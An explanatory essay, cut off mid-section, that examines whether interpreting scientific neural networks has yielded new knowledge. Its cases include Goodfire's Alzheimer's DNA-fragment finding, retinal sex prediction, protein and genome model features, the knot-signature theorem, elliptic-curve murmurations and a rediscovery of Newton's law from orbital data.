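In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, published a study of cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between the spools. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) wind around the spool and another 20 or so sit beside it, so the most common fragment in blood plasma is about 167 base pairs long. Fragment lengths therefore contain some information about how the dead cell packed its DNA.

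Prima Mente's network Pleiades has seven billion parameters and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token is either a letter of the sequence or a mark for a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps control which genes a cell uses. The 2025 preprint that introduced it, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, claims high accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

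A blood sample contains millions of DNA fragments, and Prima Mente kept only those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between the cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. A second network combined Pleiades's activations for these fragments into one list of numbers per region, combined those lists into one per person, and used the result to classify the person. The team trained it on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The patients and healthy controls were similar in age and sex. The team then tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, which differed from the first in age, method of diagnosis, and any effects of how the samples were collected and sequenced.

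### Nine features that follow fragment length

Goodfire began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. They recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately but did less well on where in the genome it came from. To find out which information the disease classifier relied on, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied gradient attribution. In its usual form, this method estimates the contribution of feature i as

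contribution ≈ fᵢ × ∂y/∂fᵢ

where fᵢ is how active the feature is, y is the classifier's score, and the derivative is how quickly the score changes as the feature changes. A feature with an activity of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 would contribute about 0.6. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had connected it with Alzheimer's.

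Gradient attribution extrapolates from the effects of tiny changes, so it gives weaker evidence of what a network uses than the removal experiments on the addition network did. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for prospective customers, mentions removing the main signals to look for weaker ones but doesn't give the results.

The team also reduced the activations to three dimensions and found that fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. They measured how sharply the curve bends and singled out the lengths of 147 and 167 base pairs, though the write-up describes the curvature near 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another. If the match holds up, it suggests that Pleiades learned something real about how cells pack DNA, but not something new, since biologists already knew both lengths.

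### A simple classifier and 25 people

Goodfire then tried to classify people without Pleiades. The team calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 candidates selected at least 90 times. They then classified people from those 11 numbers with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

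For each person, the team replaced the measurements with their ranks across regions. If a laboratory's procedure shortened all of someone's fragments equally, the ranks would stay the same. The classifier therefore depends on which regions have shorter fragments than other regions in the same person.

The results are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) scores, which give the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. If three patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two healthy people score 0.5 and 0.3, the patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The aftershock network's 85% was also an AUROC score.

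| Information in the classifier | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so the classifier probably does better than chance, but it could be nearly useless or nearly perfect. The interval for methylation includes 0.78, the AUROC for fragment length. With so few people, one person can change the AUROC substantially. If the cohort had 12 patients and 13 controls, for example, moving one patient from the lowest score to the highest would raise it by 0.08.

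The gap between the two classifiers is 0.23, and the overlap between their intervals doesn't show that they are equally good. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the two results as independent, puts the true gap between −0.09 and 0.55. Both classifiers were tested on the same 25 people, so comparing them person by person might narrow this range, but Goodfire doesn't report such a comparison. Its claim that fragment length generalises better than methylation is the best guess from these data, but they don't establish it.

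### Alzheimer's or something that comes with it

Goodfire lists confounding among the study's limitations. A confounder is something other than the disease that differs between patients and controls and also affects the measurement. For instance, people with Alzheimer's might take different medicines or have more infections.

In *Fragmentation signatures in cancer patients*, to which the journal later added a correction, Curtis, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 941 blood samples from 882 people. While looking for hidden cancers in people with blood clots in their veins, they noticed that patients with clots but no cancer also had the DNA fragment patterns that doctors associate with cancer. Patients with lupus or one of two other autoimmune diseases had similar patterns. In all four conditions, the ratio of short fragments (100 to 150 base pairs) to longer ones (151 to 220) was higher than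 in cancer patients who had little tumour DNA in their blood. The patterns were also stronger when markers of inflammation were higher. A classifier trained to separate cancer patients from healthy people would therefore raise many false alarms in patients with these conditions.

A classifier for Alzheimer's might be picking up inflammation in the same way. Goodfire's final classifier scored only 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62) on data from people with Parkinson's disease, which is partial evidence against this. It should have scored higher if it were detecting some general effect of being old and ill. But a classifier that had learned a quirk of its Alzheimer's samples would also fail on Parkinson's, so the result counts against one kind of confounder but gives little evidence about others.

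Studies that measured DNA fragments directly, rather than interpreting a neural network, have had mixed results. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 base pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes it unlikely that Alzheimer's shortens DNA fragments much in general. The finding doesn't contradict Goodfire's, because Goodfire's classifier compares regions within each person.

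Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, studied 1,576 people and found changes in a range of conditions. They consider the changes specific to each disease, which is encouraging for developing a test. Inside Precision Medicine reports that the conditions included heart disease and diabetes. Both are common at the age when people develop Alzheimer's, so a larger study would have to record whether participants have them.

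The most direct support comes from *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a dataset in a European archive. Its description reports that fragment analysis detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 people. It also reports that fragment sizes change with age, so it matters that Goodfire's main cohort was balanced for age.

### How new the finding was

Fragment length was a familiar measurement long before Pleiades. Curtis and colleagues say it was first used as a marker for cancer more than 25 years ago. Goodfire knew this literature and used it, along with the network, to choose what to measure. Goodfire claims novelty for applying the measurement to Alzheimer's, which it says nobody had systematically explored.

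*Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, mentions a comparison of blood plasma from patients and healthy people that found notable differences in fragmentation and suggested using them for diagnosis. If the Alzheimer's signal is real, the network led its makers to a quantity that was already known, in a role that a few specialists had already considered. The aftershock study, in which the researchers worked from the network's outputs, had a similar outcome.

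Goodfire's research post describes the contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning help in deciding which of thousands of possible signals deserve laboratory time. That seems fair, because Prima Mente had a huge number of candidates and used the features to focus on one group of them. Goodfire's sales page, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, makes a stronger claim, calling the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data for many uses). Prima Mente was Goodfire's customer, so the stronger claim needs support from people without a commercial interest in it.

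That support is not yet available. Goodfire's customer page says that the biomarkers are still undergoing experimental validation and that a publication will follow. The trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades is part of a live clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. A good result there would show that the network's predictions are useful, but not that fragment length is the reason or that the disease causes the changes in the fragments.

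### Sex in photographs of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell men from women with an AUROC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists, who look at such photographs every day, did not know that this was possible.

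Anyone can check the network's predictions against the patients' records, but it was unclear which features the network had used. The result itself was also in doubt for a while. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated it. In 2021, a team of clinicians did so by training a model on 84,743 photographs without writing any code. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUROC of 0.93 on photographs from the same collection.

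On 252 photographs from a different hospital, that model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most of the fall came from eyes with disease of the fovea, the small central pit that gives the sharpest vision. The model classified 69.4% of those eyes correctly, compared with 85.4% of healthy ones. It therefore seems to depend on something in or near the fovea. Because it also worked on healthy eyes from the second hospital, its accuracy probably doesn't come from a quirk of the first collection.

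Some of the difference could be described in terms that eye doctors already used. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises earlier work by the same authors, who had measured the angles of blood vessels, the shape and position of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), and the colour around it. A simple formula built from these measurements predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's discs were more oval, their images had more green and blue, and their upper artery ran closer to the fovea. The formula did not require a network, but it leaves a good part of the network's 0.97 unexplained.

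### Teaching the difference to ophthalmologists

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to recognise sex and drew hypotheses from visualisations of what had influenced its answers. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* (2023), a conference abstract on the same work, reports that this produced 14 testable hypotheses about the vessels and the optic disc.

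The team then tested the 14 ideas by measuring the retinas themselves. Nine held up in one independent set of images, and five of those held up again in another. In men, the vessels were longer overall, had more branching points and branches, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker, which agrees with the earlier colour measurements.

Testing twice reduced the risk of chance findings. If all 14 ideas were wrong and each test used the usual 5% threshold, an average of 0.7 would pass the first test by chance, but only 0.035 would pass both. These five differences are very likely to be real in the populations studied, regardless of what the network was doing.

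The team then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than 31 people with no expertise. *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex* (Bownds, 2023) quotes the abstract, which reports a highly significant improvement after the training, with an effect size of d = 2.63. This effect size is the average gain divided by the spread of the scores. If scores typically varied by 5 percentage points, the gain would be about 13 points. The effect size doesn't show how accurate the ophthalmologists became.

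This is probably the clearest case in medicine of people learning something new with a network's help. The differences were new to practising specialists, they passed ordinary tests on new data, and people could use them without the network. The evidence connecting them to the network's internals is weaker. The visualisations were only a guide to where to look, and the measurements don't establish whether the network counts branches or responds to something correlated with them.

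The five differences also can't fully explain these predictions. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the predictions as elusive, even after attempts to identify them with heat maps and measurements.

Being able to tell a patient's sex from an eye photograph has little direct use, but the team has since tried the approach on a medical problem. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) asked whether diabetes damages men's and women's eyes differently. They selected 2,967 images so that the two groups matched in age, ethnicity, severity of disease and other factors. Otherwise, a network could have separated the groups because one was older or sicker.

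### Recorded race in X-rays

Researchers have had much less success finding a visible cue for race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and also worked on images from other hospitals. Radiologists can't predict race from these images and did not expect a machine to do so.

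The team tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases with only 0.61. Neither cropping the images nor filtering out coarse or fine detail removed the signal. Some of the filtered images no longer looked like X-rays to a person, yet the network still predicted race well from them. The information appears to be spread over the whole image and over many scales.

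Networks that recognize a patient's race in chest X-rays may rely partly on how the images were taken rather than on the patient's body. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, showed that the way staff take and process an X-ray affects what these networks predict. If hospitals tend to X-ray some groups of patients with portable machines or different settings, a network can learn to associate those differences with race. Lotter found that this accounts for some of the effect and thinks other factors probably contribute.

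In both cases a network found something that specialists had overlooked for decades. Researchers could list, measure and teach the differences for sex, but for race they can't describe what the network's reliable predictions are based on. Self-reported race is partly a social category, so it's unclear what a complete description would be about. Treating this network's accuracy as proof of a hidden anatomical fact would go far beyond the evidence.

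### Features in protein models

Protein language models are a more natural place to look for unexpected structure than most medical networks, because they learn from sequences alone instead of predicting labels that people supplied. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Meta released ESM-2 in 2022, having trained it to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences.

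*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2's activations and compared their features with labels in the expert-curated database Swiss-Prot. It found up to 2,548 features per layer that corresponded to known biology, covering as many as 143 concepts such as binding sites and structural motifs. By contrast, at most 46 individual neurons per layer corresponded clearly to 15 concepts.

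The comparison works only for concepts that Swiss-Prot already contains, but mismatches can be informative. Suppose a feature is active on 40 proteins, 38 of which are labeled with the same motif. Either the feature is wrong about the other two, or their labels are missing. Simon and Zou found a protein that seemed to be missing its label for the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. A second database, InterPro, supported the conclusion that the label was missing.

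That is a useful correction to Swiss-Prot, but InterPro already had the information. As in this case, support for such a proposal usually comes from another computer analysis of the sequence, not from an experiment on the protein.

Many other features matched no label. Simon and Zou used a language model to write descriptions of some of them from the proteins on which they were active. These descriptions can't be checked against a database because it has no entries for the features.

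### Features in genome models

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is a similar model for DNA, trained on sequences from all the main branches of life. Goodfire worked with the institute to study the model's internals. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) report finding features in the model for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for the sites where regulatory proteins attach, and for elements of protein structure such as helices. The training data had no labels for any of these.

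One feature was active on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's DNA. It was also active on certain short sequences that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. The short sequences also come from viruses, so the feature had grouped two things that look different in an annotated genome but have a common origin. Biologists could recognise the connection because they already knew about it.

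According to Goodfire's sales page, Evo 2 also represents the tree of life as a curved surface in its activations, with closely related species near each other. This too is a rediscovery, but an impressive one because nobody had taught the model any evolutionary history.

Checking against known biology is also the standard method in smaller projects. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) extracted 8,192 features from a compact DNA model and compared them with sites on chromosome 14 where regulatory proteins are known to attach. *Genome-Factory* (2025), which describes a software library for such models, fits its features to measurements that biologists already have. It warns users to treat this as an initial step, "rather than a fully validated tool for biological discovery".

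Goodfire's work with the Mayo Clinic might eventually provide a stronger test. The company says its reading of a genome model gives state-of-the-art results on about 839,000 entries in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their links to disease. It has also published predictions for all 4.2 million entries. Nobody yet knows whether many of these variants are harmful, so as laboratories classify more of them, they will be checking predictions made beforehand.

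Laboratory work has confirmed some achievements of these models by testing their outputs. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then built many of them, and sixteen worked. The experiment shows that the models have learned a good deal about what makes a virus viable, but biologists can't tell from it what the models have learned. People can name many of the features described above, but have mostly checked them against databases rather than in the laboratory.

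### Stored motifs and the physics of folding

ESM-2's activations can be used to predict which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) argue that the model has learned simpler statistical patterns in evolved sequences rather than the physics of folding, which people understand only partly.

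Researchers became suspicious of structure predictors built on protein language models because of their results for isoforms, alternative versions of a protein that may lack a piece of the chain. Without that piece, the protein's usual shape is often physically impossible, but the predictors sometimes gave nearly that shape anyway.

To find out what ESM-2 uses, the team changed the amino acid at one position and recorded how the model's predictions changed at every other position. Write J(i, a, j, b) for the change in the score of amino acid b at position j when position i becomes a. For each pair of positions, the 20 × 20 = 400 changes can be combined into one number:

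S(i, j) = √(Σₐ Σ_b J(i, a, j, b)²)

A large S(i, j) means the model treats the two positions as connected. If changing position 10 shifts only two of the scores at position 50, by 3 and 4, then S(10, 50) = √(9 + 16) = 5. An unconnected pair would have a value near zero.

The connected pairs matched the model's predicted contacts and closely resembled the output of older statistical methods that rely on coevolution. If two amino acids touch and one mutates into a larger one, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller, so the two positions vary together across many species. The older methods detect this by counting, without any physics of forces or energy.

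The team then hid most of a protein, leaving only the stretches around two touching segments visible. ESM-2 could recover the contact well from these local windows, but a model that worked out the fold from physical principles should need the rest of the chain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores pairs of motifs that tend to occur together and looks up their contacts.

The motif pairs that ESM-2 stores reflect real contacts in proteins, and the model covers an enormous number of protein families that researchers used to analyse one at a time. But it probably contains a very large catalogue of these pairs rather than a new law of folding. ESM-2 is several years old, and models that learn from structures as well as sequences might differ.

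Models of whole cells seem to have a similar gap. Geneformer and scGPT learned from measurements of how active each gene is in millions of individual cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compares the two models' features and finds that they capture organized biological knowledge but little about which genes switch which others on or off. Two genes can be active in the same cells because one controls the other, or because a third gene controls both, and measurements of undisturbed cells often can't distinguish these cases. Biologists distinguish them by turning one gene down and measuring how the others respond. A network trained only on undisturbed cells may therefore lack information about which genes control which, however well researchers learn to interpret the network.

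## What networks have shown in mathematics and physics

Mathematics and astronomy are better fields than biology for testing whether a network that predicts accurately has found the underlying law. ESM-2 predicts protein contacts well, apparently without having learned the physics of folding, but biologists can't easily settle such cases because they have no complete law to compare with the network. Mathematicians can try to prove a candidate law, and physicists have known the law behind the planets' orbits since Newton.

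### Three measurements out of twelve

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is stretched or moved without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which volumes and lengths have definite values. Others come from algebra, such as the signature, a whole number that limits what kinds of surface the knot can bound in four dimensions. The two kinds of invariant belong to different branches of mathematics, and hardly any results connected them.

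*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) looked for a connection between a knot's signature and its geometry. The team, from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, computed the signature and about a dozen geometric invariants for large collections of knots, including 1.7 million with up to 16 crossings and about a million random ones. They trained a network with three layers of 300 units to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of the knots outside its training data, compared with 25% for guessing, and was never off by more than 2.

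This result suggested that a relationship existed, but not what it was. To find out which measurements mattered, the team calculated the sensitivity of the network's error to each one:

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is one of the measurements and L is the error. Suppose raising the volume by 0.01 changes the error by 0.0002 on average, and raising another measurement by the same amount changes it by 0.005. The sensitivities are 0.02 and 0.5, so the second measurement is worth examining first. Calculating the derivatives requires access to the network's parameters, but it doesn't require knowing what any activation represents.

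Three numbers stood out, all describing the cusp, the part of the surrounding space next to the knot. The cusp's boundary is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which can be cut open into a parallelogram. One side of the parallelogram runs along the knot and has length λ. The other side goes once around the strand and may lean, so describing it takes two numbers, the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ. A new network given only these three numbers did about as well as the first.

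### Natural slope and the knots that broke the first conjecture

The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, which has slope zero. It turned out to be roughly twice the knot's signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples.

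| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.9279 | 0.7237 + 1.0160i | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.7228 | −1.2838 + 0.5145i | −18.61 | −9.30 | −8 |

For the stevedore knot, the formula gives 3.9279 × 0.7237 / (0.7237² + 1.0160²) ≈ 1.83. The relationship is only approximate, but a linear model using only the slope also predicted 78% of signatures correctly. The slope therefore captures everything the network had extracted from the geometry, and people can calculate it by hand.

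The team's first conjecture was that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where σ is the signature and vol is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large data sets supported it. The team then built about 36,000 knots from braids of a special form, chosen to test the conjecture where it seemed most likely to fail, and some of them broke it.

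Twisting a knot is the easiest way to see the failure. Giving q full twists to three strands that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9q but twice the signature by only about −8q. After 100 twists, the gap between the two has grown by about 100, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Random knots seldom contain so much twisting in one place, so the false statement had held for millions of them.

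The theorem that the team finally proved includes another geometric measurement, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop that can't shrink to a point:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

Heavy twisting creates a short loop, which raises the right-hand side, so the twisted knots no longer break the rule. The injectivity radius had been among the next most important measurements in the sensitivity analysis. No tested knot required a value of c above about 0.234, and the team thinks 0.3 may be enough for all knots. A second theorem replaces the radius with corrections for the short loops.

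According to DeepMind (2021), nobody knew of a direct connection between the signature and the geometry, and existing theory did not suggest one. The network had no part in the proof, which constructs a surface bounded by the knot and applies an older theorem about signatures. Mathematicians can also apply the result to surgery on a knot, which means removing a tube around the knot and gluing it back differently. A few ways of doing this, called exceptional, destroy the hyperbolic geometry. The theorem implies that these lie within a short range set by the signature, and apparently nobody had noticed this before.

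### Whether the knot theorem needed a network

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks the *Nature* paper and especially the press overstated what the network did. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021), he divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two of them. Their only result was that three particular measurements largely predict the signature. Deep learning works best on images or text, where there are thousands of low-level inputs and no small group of them determines the answer. The knot problem had twelve inputs, three of them relevant, a simple formula and almost three million examples, so Davis expects that conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older learning method, would have worked.

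Davis is probably right about the support vector machine, which can fit curves. The simplest conventional method, a straight-line fit to the original measurements, might well have missed the formula, because the formula multiplies λ by one part of μ and divides by the square of μ's length. A straight line fit the data after people had defined the slope. Davis did not run the comparison, and he bases his estimate on the form of the answer, which nobody knew at the start.

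Davies and colleagues concede some of this in their paper, describing their sensitivity measure as broadly similar to one in classical statistics and acknowledging that other tools are sometimes more effective. Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding intuition". He argues that an intuitive idea makes sense to a person, whereas the network only indicated which features seemed to matter. Geordie Williamson, one of the mathematicians on the project, still defends the connection with intuition in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023). He thinks deep learning is most useful for spotting patterns, guessing where counterexamples might lie and choosing which part of a calculation to do next.

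Davis does not extend his main criticism to the project's other result, which concerns symmetric groups, the ways of rearranging a list. Mathematicians attach a polynomial to certain pairs of rearrangements, and according to a 40-year-old conjecture, each pair's unlabeled graph determines its polynomial. The graphs can have 362,880 nodes, too many for anyone to picture. The team trained a network on about 24,000 graphs and looked for the parts of the graphs that most affected its predictions. Those parts contained unusually many edges of one type, called extremal reflections, although the team had never given the network the edge types.

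The mathematicians had not expected this, and it led them to a way of splitting each graph into two pieces and to a proof that the polynomial can be calculated from one particular split. Checks on about three million cases suggest that any split of this kind works. If so, the old conjecture is true for symmetric groups. Davis accepts that ordinary statistics would not have been enough here. He also points out that the team designed this network around existing knowledge of the problem, and that it became much more accurate once the mathematicians had chosen a better form of input.

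### Predicting the rank of an elliptic curve

The knot theorists were looking for a relationship, but another group found one in number theory while trying to understand why its classifiers worked so well.

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Number theorists want to find its rational solutions, those in which x and y are fractions or whole numbers. The curve's rank is 0 if it has finitely many rational solutions and positive if it has infinitely many. No known method is proven to calculate the rank of every curve.

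It is much easier to count solutions modulo a prime number p, which means using only the numbers from 0 to p − 1 and asking that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by p. For y² + y = x³ − x and p = 11, the pair x = 7, y = 2 is a solution because the two sides are 6 and 336, which both leave a remainder of 6. There are 16 such pairs, and mathematicians add one more solution "at infinity". They then record

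a_p = p + 1 − (number of solutions)

so a₁₁ = 12 − 17 = −5. A lower a_p means more solutions.

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver trained simple classifiers to predict the rank of a curve from its list of a_p values. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a logistic regression distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 96.1%, and rank 1 from rank 2 with 99.9%. Some success was to be expected, because Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had conjectured in the 1960s that the rank is tied to the a_p values. Their conjecture leads to a weighted sum much like the one a logistic regression calculates.

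Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) reports that the team didn't know why its classifiers were so accurate, so Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out. The team's database sorted curves by conductor, a number built from the primes at which a curve has bad reduction. Pozdnyakov took the roughly 10,000 curves with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000 and plotted the average a_p at each prime, separately for rank 0 and rank 1. The averages formed two clear waves. Oliver thought the picture looked like a flock of starlings, so the team called the pattern a murmuration, the word for such a flock.

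Yang-Hui He and colleagues give the averages for a smaller group of curves, those with conductors from 200 to 400. Across these three primes, the wave for odd ranks rises above zero and falls back.

| Prime | Average a_p, even rank | Average a_p, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

Number theorists expect curves of higher rank to have more solutions, so they would have expected the last column to stay negative. The waves also keep their shape at larger scales, and if the conductors double, the peaks move to primes about twice as large. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed this by computing data for more than a billion curves. He then wrote to two leading number theorists, Peter Sarnak and Michael Rubinstein, to ask if they knew an explanation, but they did not.

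The discovery also took luck. If the database had sorted the curves in another way, the waves would have disappeared. Experts usually rescale a_p so that it can't exceed 1, which makes the waves small. Pozdnyakov didn't know to do this, and Oliver thinks the team would have missed the waves if he had.

### How much of the discovery came from the classifiers

Anyone who averaged a_p over the right curves could have seen the waves without a classifier. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have found them in their data from the 1950s. The classifiers gave researchers a reason to look, because their accuracy implied that curves of different rank have systematically different lists of a_p. Comparing averages is an obvious next step.

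The waves also appear in the numbers that the learning methods produce. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weighted sum that varies most across the data, without using labels. When He and colleagues applied it to lists of 564 values of a_p for each curve, the weights rose and fell with the primes in the same wave, although nobody had sorted the curves by rank. But Oliver told Quanta Magazine that the team only later understood that the oscillations found by machine learning were the murmurations.

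In *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves* (2026), Bieri, Costa and colleagues asked whether someone could have found the murmuration pattern by inspecting a network. They trained networks to predict a curve's rank and, as in the knot project, measured how sensitive the scores were to each input. Early in training, the sensitivities for ranks 0 and 1 followed the murmuration pattern. For curves with conductors up to 10,000, the pattern then faded, and the sensitivities came to resemble the weights in Mestre–Nagao sums, which number theorists already used to estimate ranks.

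The early wave appears because a network that starts with very small weights first moves them in the direction of the difference between the average rank-1 curve and the average rank-0 curve, and that difference is the murmuration. Bieri and colleagues think someone with the insight to examine these early sensitivities could conceivably predict the murmurations from them.

The finished network was right for 99.81% of the test curves, but a researcher who had inspected only that network would have seen mostly a familiar formula. For the largest conductors the team studied, around 300,000, the wave became visible when they used much larger primes, and it then lasted throughout training. But using the larger primes reduced accuracy from 98.34% to 96.63%, so the new pattern was easiest to see in networks that predicted less accurately.

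### Proofs of the murmurations

Mathematicians began to explain the waves within about a year. In *Murmurations and explicit formulas*, Cowan (2023) traced them to a standard equation of number theory that connects the a_p values to the zeros of a function attached to each curve. His explanation was heuristic because it ignored an error term that nobody understands well.

In *Murmurations*, Zubrilina (2023) gave the first proof. It concerns modular forms, a class of functions that have similar lists of coefficients and show the same waves. She found an exact formula for the shape of the wave. Others have since proved similar results for other objects in number theory.

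The pattern has been harder to prove for elliptic curves, even though it first appeared there. Each curve corresponds to a modular form, but these forms are only a small part of the family Zubrilina studied. Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, explain that the larger families have trace formulas, which let mathematicians calculate the averages directly. Cowan proved a version for elliptic curves in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024), but the proof depends on several unproved conjectures.

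Sawin and Sutherland avoid unproved assumptions by changing the question. They order the curves by the size of A and B instead of by conductor, and they average over a range of coefficients for each curve before averaging over the curves. They conjecture an exact formula for the primes in such a range. They prove a closely related formula that uses the numbers left after removing multiples of more and more small primes, rather than the primes themselves. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (Kumar, 2026) shows how short the range can be in a simpler version that uses all whole numbers. It also confirms that nobody has proved a full formula for elliptic curves. The pattern Pozdnyakov plotted is supported by more than a billion curves and by proofs of related cases, but it isn't yet a theorem.

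### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Physicists have run the opposite kind of test, checking whether a network has found a law that is already known. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the acceleration of each of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They used 30 years of NASA's position data, in half-hour steps.

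The network calculated the acceleration of body i as

aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ f(mᵢ, mⱼ, **r**ᵢⱼ)

Here **r**ᵢⱼ is the displacement between bodies i and j, and the sum runs over all the other bodies. Training had to find the function f, an ordinary neural network, and one number m for each body except the Sun, whose m the team fixed at 1. The team supplied the rest, including two of Newton's laws. They built in the second law, force equals mass times acceleration, by dividing the total force by m, and the third by making the force of i on j equal and opposite to the force of j on i. They also used displacements so that the solar system's location would not matter, and rotated the data at random to encourage the network to ignore its orientation.

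After training, f was still a large set of parameters. The team took 500 examples of its inputs and outputs and applied symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas. The search combines variables, constants and operations such as multiplication, and it favours formulas that gain a lot of accuracy for little extra complexity. The best formula was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

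Lemos and colleagues also tested the equation by using it to fit the masses again. The results matched the true values almost perfectly, though the network had never received those values. The equation also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. A correct law also holds at distances that no planet in the training data reached, where a network is unreliable.

The team presents this as validating the method, since Newton's law was already known. Searching for a formula directly in the orbital data would have taken far longer, because the program would have had to find the masses and the force law at the same time.

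### Accurate orbits without a force law

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a network much less help. They trained a transformer to continue the paths of planets as a language model continues a text. It predicted the orbits very well, and they then asked whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics.

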